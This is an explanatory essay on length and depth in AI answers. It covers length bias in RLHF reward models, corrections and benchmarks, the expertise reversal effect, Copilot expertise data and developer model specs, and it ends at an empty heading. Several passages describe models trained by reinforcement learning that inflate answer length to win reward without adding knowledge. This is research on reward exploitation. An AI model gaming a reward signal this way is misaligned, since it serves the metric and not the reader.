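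The best evidence on this point in Zhang and colleagues' data is that raters had strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, well below the overall rates of divergence. If verbosity played a part in these pairs as often as in diverging pairs generally, about one pair in twenty had a strong disagreement involving length. The pairs were not chosen to differ in length, so that figure could understate how much people would care about a choice between 50 words and 500. Raters also have little at stake, unlike a nurse who has to read a trial report and can't follow the default explanation.

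## Whether the preference for longer answers is a bias

Raters disagree about length, but in most preference datasets they choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one. They may do so because they want fuller explanations, in which case the typical user likes detail. But if they are misjudging the answers, training may have taught models to give long answers by default when few readers want them.

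A reward model has a length bias if it gives a higher score to the longer of two answers with the same content:

r(x, longer) > r(x, shorter), when both answers convey the same things

The definition applies equally to a human rater and a language model acting as judge. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, similarly aim for a corrected score that changes with the content but barely changes when only the length does.

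If an editor cuts the 250-word explanation of p-values to 150 words by deleting filler and a repeated definition, a rater who still prefers the original shows length bias. If the cut also removes the warning against misreading p-values, the rater may want the extra content. A rater who knows no statistics might choose the longer version because its length suggests more effort. That guess is often reasonable with human writers, because people who know more about a subject can usually write more about it. It becomes unreliable once training rewards a model for length, since the model can add words without adding knowledge.

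The definition is hard to apply because whether two answers have the same content depends partly on the reader. A child may rely entirely on the coin example to understand the idea, even though a statistician would learn nothing new from it.

### How much of the reward came from length

The best-known measurement is by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) by reinforcement learning on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human ratings of long answers to open questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites, and RLCD contains dialogues in which a program produced both the better and the worse reply. Training increased the average length of answers on all three sets, from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

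To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, *A Long Way to Go* sorted the answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT and Stack comparisons are shaky because few answers from before and after training fell in the same band. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share was 15% on WebGPT and 19% on RLCD.

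Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that sees only the number of tokens:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language-model judges chose the resulting answers over the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For ordinary training with a learned reward, the rates were 58%, 58% and 63%.

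This shows how little those reward models added to a word count, but it doesn't show that the extra words lacked content. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens. The judges preferred these only 48% of the time, so they weren't judging by length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to fill the extra space with description. If so, rewarding length also produced some content.

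The reward models also exaggerated the raters' preference for longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the WebGPT raters' choices only 56% of the time, but among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. The reward model learned very little from most comparisons, and the longer answer had won in most of those it learned with confidence. When the researchers balanced the data so that long and short answers won equally often, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens and judges preferred them to those from ordinary training 57% of the time.

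In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models' preferences depend on the question. They deleted or replaced the question and had six reward models compare the same two answers again. The models kept their preference in more than 85% of cases. Some of this consistency is reasonable, since a garbled answer is bad whatever the question. But the same models did no better than chance at identifying which of two answers obeyed an explicit length limit, so their preference for long answers is very unlikely to reflect what the person asking wanted.

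Newer reward models often err in the other direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where a solution can be lengthened and stay correct. A language model solved each problem and then rewrote its correct solution more wordily, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to a wrong one equally often whether the correct one is concise or wordy. An older model favoured the wordy version, but several leading ones penalised it and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

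### Rating an answer and using it

A rater's choice between two answers is an imperfect guide to which one would help a user more. Because the rater sees both side by side, an explanation without the warning about p-values looks incomplete next to one that includes it, though a nurse who read only the first might never notice the omission. A long answer is also less of a burden to the rater, whose job is to read both answers, than to the nurse, who has a trial report to get through. The rater doesn't have to act on the answer either, so the rating doesn't reflect whether the nurse goes on to misread the report.

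A longer answer also takes more time to check because it usually makes more claims, and a rater who can't check them all has to judge by appearance. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, report that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly prefer features such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. Someone who uses an answer sometimes discovers an error without checking for it, for instance when the code in it fails to run.

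These are good reasons to expect raters to overvalue length, but data from Stack Exchange are some evidence that the rating procedure is not the only cause of the preference for longer answers. People who vote there often have a technical problem, and some have presumably tried the answers. If using answers removed the preference for length, longer ones should win less often on Stack Exchange than among WebGPT's raters. They won 60% of comparisons on Stack Exchange and 56% in WebGPT. However, the two collections differ in many other ways, and a long answer on Stack Exchange may come from someone who knows more. A direct test would give each person a single answer and measure how well they did the task it was meant to help with.

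### Three ways to correct a reward model

Kim and colleagues created the pairs of answers that the definition calls for. They started from 699,000 comparisons, kept those in which the preferred answer was clearly but not extremely longer, and drew 50,000 at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then wrote some variants that kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by inserting or deleting filler, and others that kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details. A classifier discarded the variants that failed, leaving about 940,000.

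If a reward model prefers answer A to a shorter answer B, but switches to B when A is replaced with a meaning-preserving variant cut to B's length, the original preference probably depended on length. A pair counted as biased if more than half of these comparisons produced a switch, and 47% of pairs met this threshold. That figure doesn't measure bias among human raters, because a reward model made the comparisons and the researchers had kept only pairs in which the longer answer won.

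Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A for the biased pairs. They also trained it to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content. The final training set had 412,286 comparisons, and the reward model had 3 billion parameters.

They tested the corrected reward model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. When voters had preferred a much shorter answer, the original reward model agreed with them 25% of the time and the corrected one 49%. A chat model trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers 45% shorter than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate against Meta's Llama 2 was 37%, compared with 19% for the model trained with the original.

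The gain in the chat model is large, but the evidence about the reward model is weaker than it looks, because random guessing would also match those voters' choices half the time. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the corrected version averaged 51%, and accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. The training clearly weakened the preference for length, but on these tests the model did not become good at rating content.

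Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, start from the shape of the relation between length and reward. Earlier corrections were often linear, which is right only if every extra token adds the same undeserved bonus. If the bonus levels off as answers get longer, a linear correction will subtract too much from very long answers or too little from short ones.

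Their method first trains an ordinary reward model on 30,000 comparisons from a dialogue dataset published by Anthropic. A small second network then learns to predict the reward from the token count alone. In the last stage the reward model trains on

preference loss + | correlation between r(x, y) and f(length of y) |

where f is the curve that the small network has learned. The first term keeps the model's choices close to the raters', and the second pushes it towards scores that length can't predict. The two networks take turns, eight steps at a time, so that the curve keeps up with the changing reward model. In the preprint, the fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, after which there is no clear pattern.

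When the corrected 7-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of eight answers, the average length of its choices fell from 170 to 146 tokens, and the length-adjusted win rate against the starting model rose from 70.3% to 72.8%. But the method removes whatever part of the reward follows the curve, including any part that longer answers earned by explaining more, because it doesn't hold content fixed as the pairs in Kim and colleagues' work do. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a real preference for detailed answers, so the right correlation may not be zero.

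Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on that possibility. Their reward model produces a quality score q and a length score l for every answer, along with a weight w that depends on the question:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) × l(x, y)

Extra terms in the loss make l follow the token count and keep q uncorrelated with it. The model can then learn a high w for questions where people tend to choose long answers and a low w for others. Bu and colleagues trained the model on WebGPT, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and compared it with ODIN, an earlier method that also scores length separately but then discards that score.

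The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model agreed with the raters.

| Reward model | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: uncorrected | 80.1 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues: fitted curve | 71.2 | 67.4 | 69.0 |
| Bu and colleagues: uncorrected | 80.6 | 35.8 | 62.2 |
| Bu and colleagues: ODIN | 54.9 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
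| Bu and colleagues: adaptive weight | 69.5 | 53.5 | 63.2 |

Each correction improved accuracy where raters chose the shorter answer and reduced it where they chose the longer one. Only the adaptive method raised overall accuracy, by one percentage point. With two other starting models, its overall accuracy was slightly below the uncorrected version's, though well above ODIN's. After reinforcement learning with the adaptive method, the model's answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261. Against the uncorrected model's answers, they won 37% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost 28%, with the rest tied.

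Bu and colleagues sorted the comparisons only by which answer had won, so the questions in the first column, which they call "length-sensitive", did not necessarily call for a long answer. The long answer may have won because it was right. A separate set of forum posts on academia, cooking, baking and law gives better evidence that the weight adapts. The influence of length on the adaptive model varied between these topics much as it did in people's ratings.

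### How evaluations adjust for length

Evaluations can have the same bias as reward models. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses a language model as a judge to compare a chat model's answers with those of a reference model, and the judge tends to favour longer answers. The length-controlled version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the chat model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the question. It then sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. In a simplified example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons has log-odds of 0.41. If 0.30 of that comes from its longer answers, the adjusted win rate is about 53%.

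Chatbot Arena's style control does something similar with human votes. Its rankings rest on a Bradley–Terry model in which each chat model has a strength, and style control adds terms for differences in length and formatting:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × (difference in length) + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists

The strengths then estimate how the models would rank if their answers had the same style. Both adjustments remove the average effect of length, including any effect of the extra content in longer answers. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. That keeps length roughly equal, but it still can't show whether a model's usual length is good.

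Researchers now also use Arena votes to test reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects cases in which people preferred the shorter of two answers, where the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and at least as heavily formatted. A reward model that simply favours length fails this test, but one that always picks the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test can't detect the overshooting that Fein and colleagues found.

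A correction can also have side effects that these measures miss. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted a fixed amount for every token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed in training without the penalty. Reward models tend to score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty is likely to remove hedges first. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift of this kind. They note that length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena don't report it either. A nurse could get a shorter explanation that sounds more certain and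 is wrong more often, while the benchmark showed only that it was shorter.

### Whether a better average is enough

Even a perfect correction for the average effect of length would only replace one standard reader with another who likes shorter answers. That would be better for people who want shorter answers than the default, but worse for those who want longer ones.

Suppose the child wants 80 words on p-values, the nurse 150, and a student with an exam coming up 400. A 250-word default is off by 170, 100 and 150 words, an average of 140. A 150-word default is off by 70, 0 and 250 words, an average of about 107, so it is closer on average but worse for the student.

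The usual reply is that this is still an improvement. A default has to have some length, and people who don't ask for a different length will get that one. The reply is strongest for length bias in the strict sense, since few readers want extra words that tell them nothing new. Even the student, who wants more explanation, isn't helped by 100 words of filler. The objection applies much more to corrections that remove the whole average effect of length, because they also remove some content that the student would have used.

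Adapting to the question helps a little, because a model like the one by Bu and colleagues can learn that some questions usually call for long answers. But its weight depends only on the prompt, not on who typed it. For example, Bu and colleagues say that people who write "Explain to me like I'm five" typically prefer longer, more detailed answers. That may well be true of adults on the Reddit forum that made the phrase popular, but it is probably wrong for a young child.

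The reply also assumes that developers can tell when the average is right. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that fits a flexible curve to length and reward. Across all questions together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.04, so the rewards appeared almost neutral on length. Among answers to the same question, however, all four of the leading reward models they tested favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them length had a stronger effect than before. Reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers to the same question, so a developer who checked only the overall figure could make the default too short for the nurse as well as the student.

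## How much knowledge an answer assumes

Two answers of the same length can assume very different amounts of knowledge, so a default answer of the right length could still confuse the child and bore the statistician. Here are four possible answers to "What is a p-value?"

| | Introductory | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Short | "A p-value measures how surprising your result would be if only chance were at work. The smaller it is, the bigger the surprise." | "The supremum, over distributions in the null hypothesis, of the probability that the test statistic is at least as extreme as its observed value." |
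| Long | 300 words about a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, showing that 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences have nine or more heads, so a fair coin does this about 1% of the time | 300 words on why p-values are uniformly distributed under a simple null hypothesis, why this fails for discrete data, and how to handle unknown parameters |

The short answers are both about two dozen words long, but a child could use only the introductory one. The child could also follow the long introductory answer, and would probably learn more from it. The statistician could use either expert answer, depending on how much time is left before the lecture.

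Models tend to make answers longer as they make them deeper. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) had four language models answer thousands of "why" questions for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. A 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 4.6 sentences for the elementary level and 8.5 for the graduate level. When the prompt didn't specify a level, its answers averaged 5.1 sentences, but their proportion of uncommon words was about the same as in its high-school answers. These default answers were therefore short for their depth, which measuring length alone would not show.

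Depth has several parts, and a reader may need more of one and less of another. One is vocabulary: the nurse needs no explanation of "placebo" but may need one of "null hypothesis". Another is the number of steps an answer skips. Getting from nine heads in ten coin flips to "about 1%" requires counting sequences, which a statistician does without thinking and a child may never have done.

Qualifications are harder to adjust, because an answer without them is easier to read but may be false. Many people explain a p-value as the probability that a result came about by chance. This explanation is simple but wrong, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that chance alone produced the result.

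Depth also depends on what the answer is for. The nurse wants to know what "p = 0.03" means for patients. A useful reply is that if the drug did nothing, about 3 trials in 100 would show a difference at least this large, and that the number doesn't measure how much patients benefit. The statistician would understand this reply, but it wouldn't help them check a definition.

An answer written for an expert contains less explanation of terms and steps but often more qualifications, so its length is a poor guide to its depth.

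### Saying as much as is needed

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) gave the best-known account of how much a speaker should say. He argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, including two about quantity: "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required". He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

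The right depth for an answer to "What is a p-value?" depends on who is asking. The child needs the coin example, but the statistician doesn't. The question itself gives some evidence about the asker, since most people who ask it don't teach statistics, but that inference would be wrong for the statistician in the example, who does.

Grice separates brevity from quantity, which concerns how much information people give. "Be brief" is one of his maxims of manner, which concern how people say things. A padded answer breaks this maxim even if the reader needs all the information in it. The short expert answer follows it but gives a child almost no information.

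Grice had doubts about his maxim against saying too much. Extra information might simply waste time, and a maxim of relevance might already rule it out. But he suggested that it could also raise side issues, or mislead people into thinking it was included for a reason. For example, a nurse who asks about a trial and gets a paragraph about composite null hypotheses may wonder whether the trial had one.

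The maxims can also conflict, as when a speaker can't say enough without going beyond the evidence. Simplifying an answer for a child creates a similar conflict between simplicity and truth. Grice thought people generally criticise long-windedness more mildly than saying something one believes to be false, which is a good reason to add a short qualification that keeps a simple answer true.

### When help gets in the way

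Research on teaching suggests that unneeded explanation can hinder experts as well as waste their time, so a model that explains everything and lets them skim may not serve them well. *The expertise reversal effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviewed experiments on teaching techniques that work very well with inexperienced learners. With more experienced learners, the same techniques often lost their advantage and sometimes did harm.

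The usual explanation involves working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. Guidance reduces the load on a beginner who is still building organised knowledge of the subject. An expert already has that knowledge and must compare the guidance with it, which takes up working memory the guidance was supposed to free.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 study in which Oksa and colleagues gave people extracts from Shakespeare, either alone or with line-by-line modern translations and explanatory notes. Novices learned more with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned more without them.

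The effect also occurs in statistics. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations*, Rey and Fischer (2013) randomly assigned 93 students to four groups. They made some students relative "experts" by adding examples and illustrations to their introductory text, and varied whether a computer program on data analysis included explanations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply what they had learned, but not when they only had to remember it. Since a better introduction was enough to turn novices into relative "experts", the depth that suits a reader might change within a single conversation.

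In *Self-explanation in the domain of statistics*, Leppink and colleagues (2012) found that students with little prior knowledge gained the most conceptual understanding from worked examples of arguments, while students who knew more gained the most from formulating the arguments themselves. An answer that skips a step may therefore be useful to students who know more.

The newest meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), combines 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, gives its main results. Learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with high support than with low support (d = 0.505), while learners with a lot of prior knowledge did worse with high support (d = −0.428). If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice given high support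 scored above about 69% of novices given low support, but the average expert scored above only about 33% of experts given low support. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities.

These figures roughly suggest that a high-support default answer would help more than it hurt if novices made up more than about 46% of readers, assuming that everyone is either a novice or an expert and that gains on different tests are comparable. The true threshold is probably lower, because the experiments measured learning from lessons. A statistician reading a chat answer can skip the coin example, but a nurse can't fill in a missing explanation.

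### Copilot's answers and its users

In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) looked for mismatches between answers and readers in real use. They started with 677,801 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024, each with at least two user messages. They kept the English conversations, dropped topics such as travel where expertise matters little, and sampled 25,033 of the rest. More than half were about programming or creative writing.

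GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, gave every conversation three labels, each on a scale of novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient and expert:

- **User expertise** is how much the user seems to know, based only on the user's messages.
- **Answer expertise** is how much Copilot seems to know, based only on Copilot's messages.
- **Implied expertise** is how much Copilot's messages suggest that the user knows. Palta and colleagues call this "gauged" expertise.

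Implied expertise is the closest of these to depth, because an answer can show great expertise without assuming that the reader knows anything about the subject. The table gives the percentage of conversations with each label.

| Type of expertise | Novice | Beginner | Intermediate | Proficient | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 63.9 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Implied | 25.7 | 14.7 | 37.2 | 21.3 | 1.1 |
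| Answer | 17.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 34.9 | 42.4 |

Answers assumed more expertise than the user had in 57.4% of conversations, less in 4.23%, and the same level in the remaining 38% or so. The answers themselves showed more expertise than the user had in 80.1% of conversations, but this is hardly a fault, since people consult language models for help.

Given the totals in the table, randomly shuffling the implied levels among the conversations would put about 59% above the user's level and 16% below it by chance. The real answers were above it almost as often, but below it only about a quarter as often. So the implied level followed the user's level to some extent, mostly in that Copilot rarely answered below it.

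Another automated method applied a rubric to the conversations to estimate users' satisfaction from −100 to 100. When users seemed to know more than Copilot, estimated satisfaction fell as the gap grew, and it was already negative at a gap of one level. It also fell when Copilot's answers implied that users knew less than they did. Both relations were weak. The fitted lines explained 11% of the variation in estimated satisfaction for answer expertise and 3% for implied expertise.

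Answers that were too expert did not lower satisfaction to a comparable degree. Users of all levels were generally more satisfied when Copilot's answers were at least proficient. Satisfaction was more strongly linked to the gap in expertise when tasks were complex. Its correlation with how far the user's expertise exceeded Copilot's was −0.29 for complex tasks, such as analysis and creative work, and −0.04 for tasks that involved only remembering or understanding, which would include "What is a p-value?"

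However, users at each level wrote more when Copilot answered at a similar level. Palta and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement and recommend a balance between giving generally expert answers and matching the user's level. Longer messages could also come from confused people asking again. The finding that novices like expert answers is based on estimated satisfaction rather than learning, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which novices learned more with support.

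### What the Copilot labels can't establish

Nobody tested what these users knew. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to treat vague or general questions as a sign of a novice and basic, introductory ones as a sign of a beginner. A statistician who typed "What is a p-value?" would very likely get one of those labels. If Copilot then answered at an intermediate level, the conversation would count as overestimating the user, although Copilot had underestimated them. The figure of 63.9% is therefore better read as the share of people who *wrote* like novices.

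In a small human check of the labels, three of the researchers each read 50 conversations and labelled both sides as beginner, intermediate or expert. They used three levels because they found the five-step scale too hard to apply. They agreed with a three-step version of the classifier at least 70% of the time. But if the beginner class combines novices and beginners, it covers about 77% of users in the full data. In a sample with that mix, a classifier that labelled every user a beginner would also agree with the labels more than 70% of the time. The paper describes no separate check of implied expertise, on which the 57.4% figure depends.

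The answer labels are also oddly distributed. Copilot was labelled a novice in 17.3% of conversations and intermediate in only 1.7%, which suggests that the novice label captured something other than simple explanations. It may have included refusals and failed attempts. These would disappoint users at any level, and could explain much of the link between low answer expertise and low satisfaction even if the depth of the answers had no effect. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational and call for experiments that vary the level of the answers.

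Better labels require an independent measure of knowledge. In *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025), people chatted with a shopping assistant to identify a hidden product, such as a particular camera or bicycle. They also rated their own knowledge and took a technical test, so the researchers could check which measure better predicted success. A chat system could also ask users about their knowledge before it answers, as the one in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) does.

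### Scoring depth and length separately

Developers can also ask raters to score depth and length directly. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) dataset contains 37,000 answers with separate scores for complexity and verbosity, as well as helpfulness, correctness and coherence. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), its successor, has scores from 0 to 4 for the same five attributes.

The complexity scale in HelpSteer2 runs from children's language to experts' language, much like the language scale in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer2 scores verbosity relative to the prompt, so answers of equal length to different prompts can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, and an answer that restates the question and gives reasons is verbose.

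These scores only partly separate depth from length. Complexity measures vocabulary and sentence structure, but not whether the answer skips steps or serves the reader's purpose. Under the guidelines, very long answers get the top verbosity score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so the statistician's extra qualifications would count as verbosity.

Separate scores are still useful, because a developer can decide how much each should count. When Wang and colleagues tested a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B, they searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench and arrived at

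total = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.80 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.40 × verbosity

Suppose the four answers about p-values have equal scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Suppose also that the introductory answers score 1 for complexity and the expert ones 4, and that the short answers score 1 for verbosity and the long ones 3. The complexity and verbosity terms then add 1.80 to the total for the short expert answer, 1.00 for the long expert one and 0.15 for the short introductory one. They subtract 0.65 for the long introductory answer, which may be the best of the four for a child. Real helpfulness scores would differ and might reverse this order, and these weights were chosen for a benchmark. But any fixed set of weights ranks the four answers in the same order for every reader.

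*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead treats the same five attributes as targets that can vary, and tests how well models can steer towards each one. For example, a target of low complexity and high verbosity would suit the child. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters compare an answer's level with the level the prompt suggests. This is closer to Grice's view of quantity, although the rater still has to guess who wrote the prompt.

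### Whether raters can judge for other people

A rater who knows what a null hypothesis is may not notice that an answer fails to explain it. Raters may also disagree about what a high-school leaver would understand. In HelpSteer2, agreement between raters was 0.43 for complexity and 0.55 for verbosity, compared with 0.79 for helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the gap arose because Wang and colleagues discarded answers on which raters disagreed widely about helpfulness, which raised agreement on that attribute in particular, and because complexity scores varied less to begin with. But even before most of the data cleaning, agreement was lower for complexity (0.29) than for helpfulness (0.47).

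Joshi and colleagues tested this kind of judgement more directly. Participants took the role of a teacher and decided whether GPT-4's explanations for 400 questions suited someone with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Three people rated each explanation. The majority rating matched the intended level for only about half of the explanations, and participants judged most of them to be at high-school level.

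That could mean that GPT-4 missed its target or that the raters misjudged the level. Explanations the researchers collected from the web for 40 of the questions matched their intended level 79% of the time, so raters can recognise levels when the differences are clear enough. But the elementary explanations came from a Reddit forum and the graduate ones from journals and research papers, so raters may have recognised the type of source without judging what a reader would understand.

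In a second study, Joshi and colleagues asked adults from each educational background to judge explanations for themselves, using GPT-4 explanations that the "teachers" had judged to be at the intended level. Readers reported whether an explanation introduced a concept that was new to them and, if so, whether it connected with something they already knew. An explanation counted as informative only if both answers were yes. This is a workable test of depth because it excludes answers too basic to teach the reader anything new as well as those too advanced to connect with what the reader knows.

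For people with graduate degrees in physics, the graduate-level explanation passed on only 19% of questions, so the teachers' approval did not reliably predict what these readers found informative. The test is hard to pass when the readers are experts, however, because a physicist may learn nothing new from even an excellent answer to "Why is the sky blue?" The short expert definition of a p-value would also fail, although it is exactly what the statistician wanted to check.

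## How a user's wording is weighed against the default

A statistician who wants to check a definition could type "formal definition of a p-value, in one sentence" and would probably get that. Most people type less, so the model has to infer from a few words what kind of answer they want.

A user who writes "in one sentence" is giving an explicit instruction. "For a slide" and "I have an exam tomorrow" are cues about the task, because they show what the answer is for. "Under a composite null" is a cue about the user's knowledge, because few people who don't know statistics would write it.

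An instruction rules out some answers, whereas a cue only changes which answer is likely to suit the reader. "In one sentence" rules out a 300-word explanation, but the sentence could still be plain or formal. A child and a statistician could both ask for one sentence, so cues about the reader's knowledge still matter once the length is settled.

Some wording is both an instruction and a cue about the user. "Explain it simply" is an instruction about depth and weak evidence that the user is a beginner, since a statistician preparing a school talk might type it too. If the model then gave a beginner's answer to the statistician's next question, about sample sizes, it would be mistaking an instruction about one answer for a fact about the person.

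### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a cue should count. Suppose 30% of the people who ask about p-values are experts, and a certain technical term appears in 40% of experts' messages and 5% of novices'. Of 1,000 askers, 300 are experts, and 120 of them use the term. The other 700 are novices, and 35 of them use it. So the chance that someone who uses the term is an expert is

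P(expert | term) = 120 / (120 + 35) ≈ 0.77

When a user uses the term, the chance that they are an expert rises from 30% to about 77%. Its absence is much weaker evidence. Of the 845 people who don't use the term, 180 are experts, so the chance falls only to 21%.

Whether the model should now give the deep answer depends on how bad each mistake is. Among the 155 people who use the term, simple answers would bore 120 experts, and deep answers would lose 35 novices. If losing a novice is three times as bad as boring an expert, deep answers do less harm (35 × 3 = 105, against 120). If it is four times as bad, simple answers do less harm (120, against 35 × 4 = 140), even though the evidence about the user is the same.

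With c at 3, adapting to the cue reduces the total loss by only 5%, even though use of the term raises the probability that someone is an expert to 77%. Giving all 1,000 people the simple answer produces a loss of 300. Giving the deep answer to those who use the term lowers this to 285, with 180 from the experts who didn't use it and 105 from the novices who did.

More cues help only if they are separate pieces of evidence. The term in the example is eight times as common among experts, so one use multiplies the odds that the user is an expert by eight. A nurse who pastes in a sentence from a trial report may include four such terms at once. Counting each term separately would put the odds that the nurse is an expert at about 1,755 to 1, even though all four came from the same copied sentence.

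The calculation shows how a user's wording should be weighed against the default, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Nobody has entered 30% or a penalty of 3 into a chat model, and a network can produce sensible answers without calculating either. In training, the nearest equivalents to these figures are raters' guesses about who wrote a prompt. Raters who seldom get lost in an answer themselves may underestimate how much it matters when a novice does.

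### What developers have written down

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should weigh instructions and cues. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the instructions of developers who build products on the models, and those of users. "Guidelines" rank last. These are defaults that people can override without mentioning them, through "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

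OpenAI used a request for code as an example to explain why such defaults are needed. The model could try to work out each time whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just code that runs, but OpenAI considered this impractical and thought it would make the model less predictable. In the terms of the example above, a guideline is the best choice before there is any evidence about the user. The document doesn't specify how strong a cue must be to override the guideline.

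OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override. But OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance and, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), wants style to depend more on users' preferences.

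A model still has a default answer after a written default is deleted. On the day of the revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise for people on its free and cheapest plans and for those who hadn't signed in. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, records that the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. So the default length of an explanation of p-values can now depend on what the reader pays, even when the question is the same.

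The revised text adds a section on context, which covers earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results. KIberblick reports that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It must weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or wrong for the audience. It should also distinguish what the user stated from what it inferred. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the developer of a revision app has told the model to write for high-school students, a user's expert vocabulary alone can't change that.

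Anthropic's constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, so offering only one would be too literal. Making substantive edits to an essay would be too liberal if the user asked for help with its flow, because they probably don't want the argument changed. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the user's unstated standards, and ask for clarification if the request is genuinely ambiguous.

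OpenAI now gives a similar pair of warnings, which Mowshowitz quotes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model how to make difficult choices.

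### Some difficult cases

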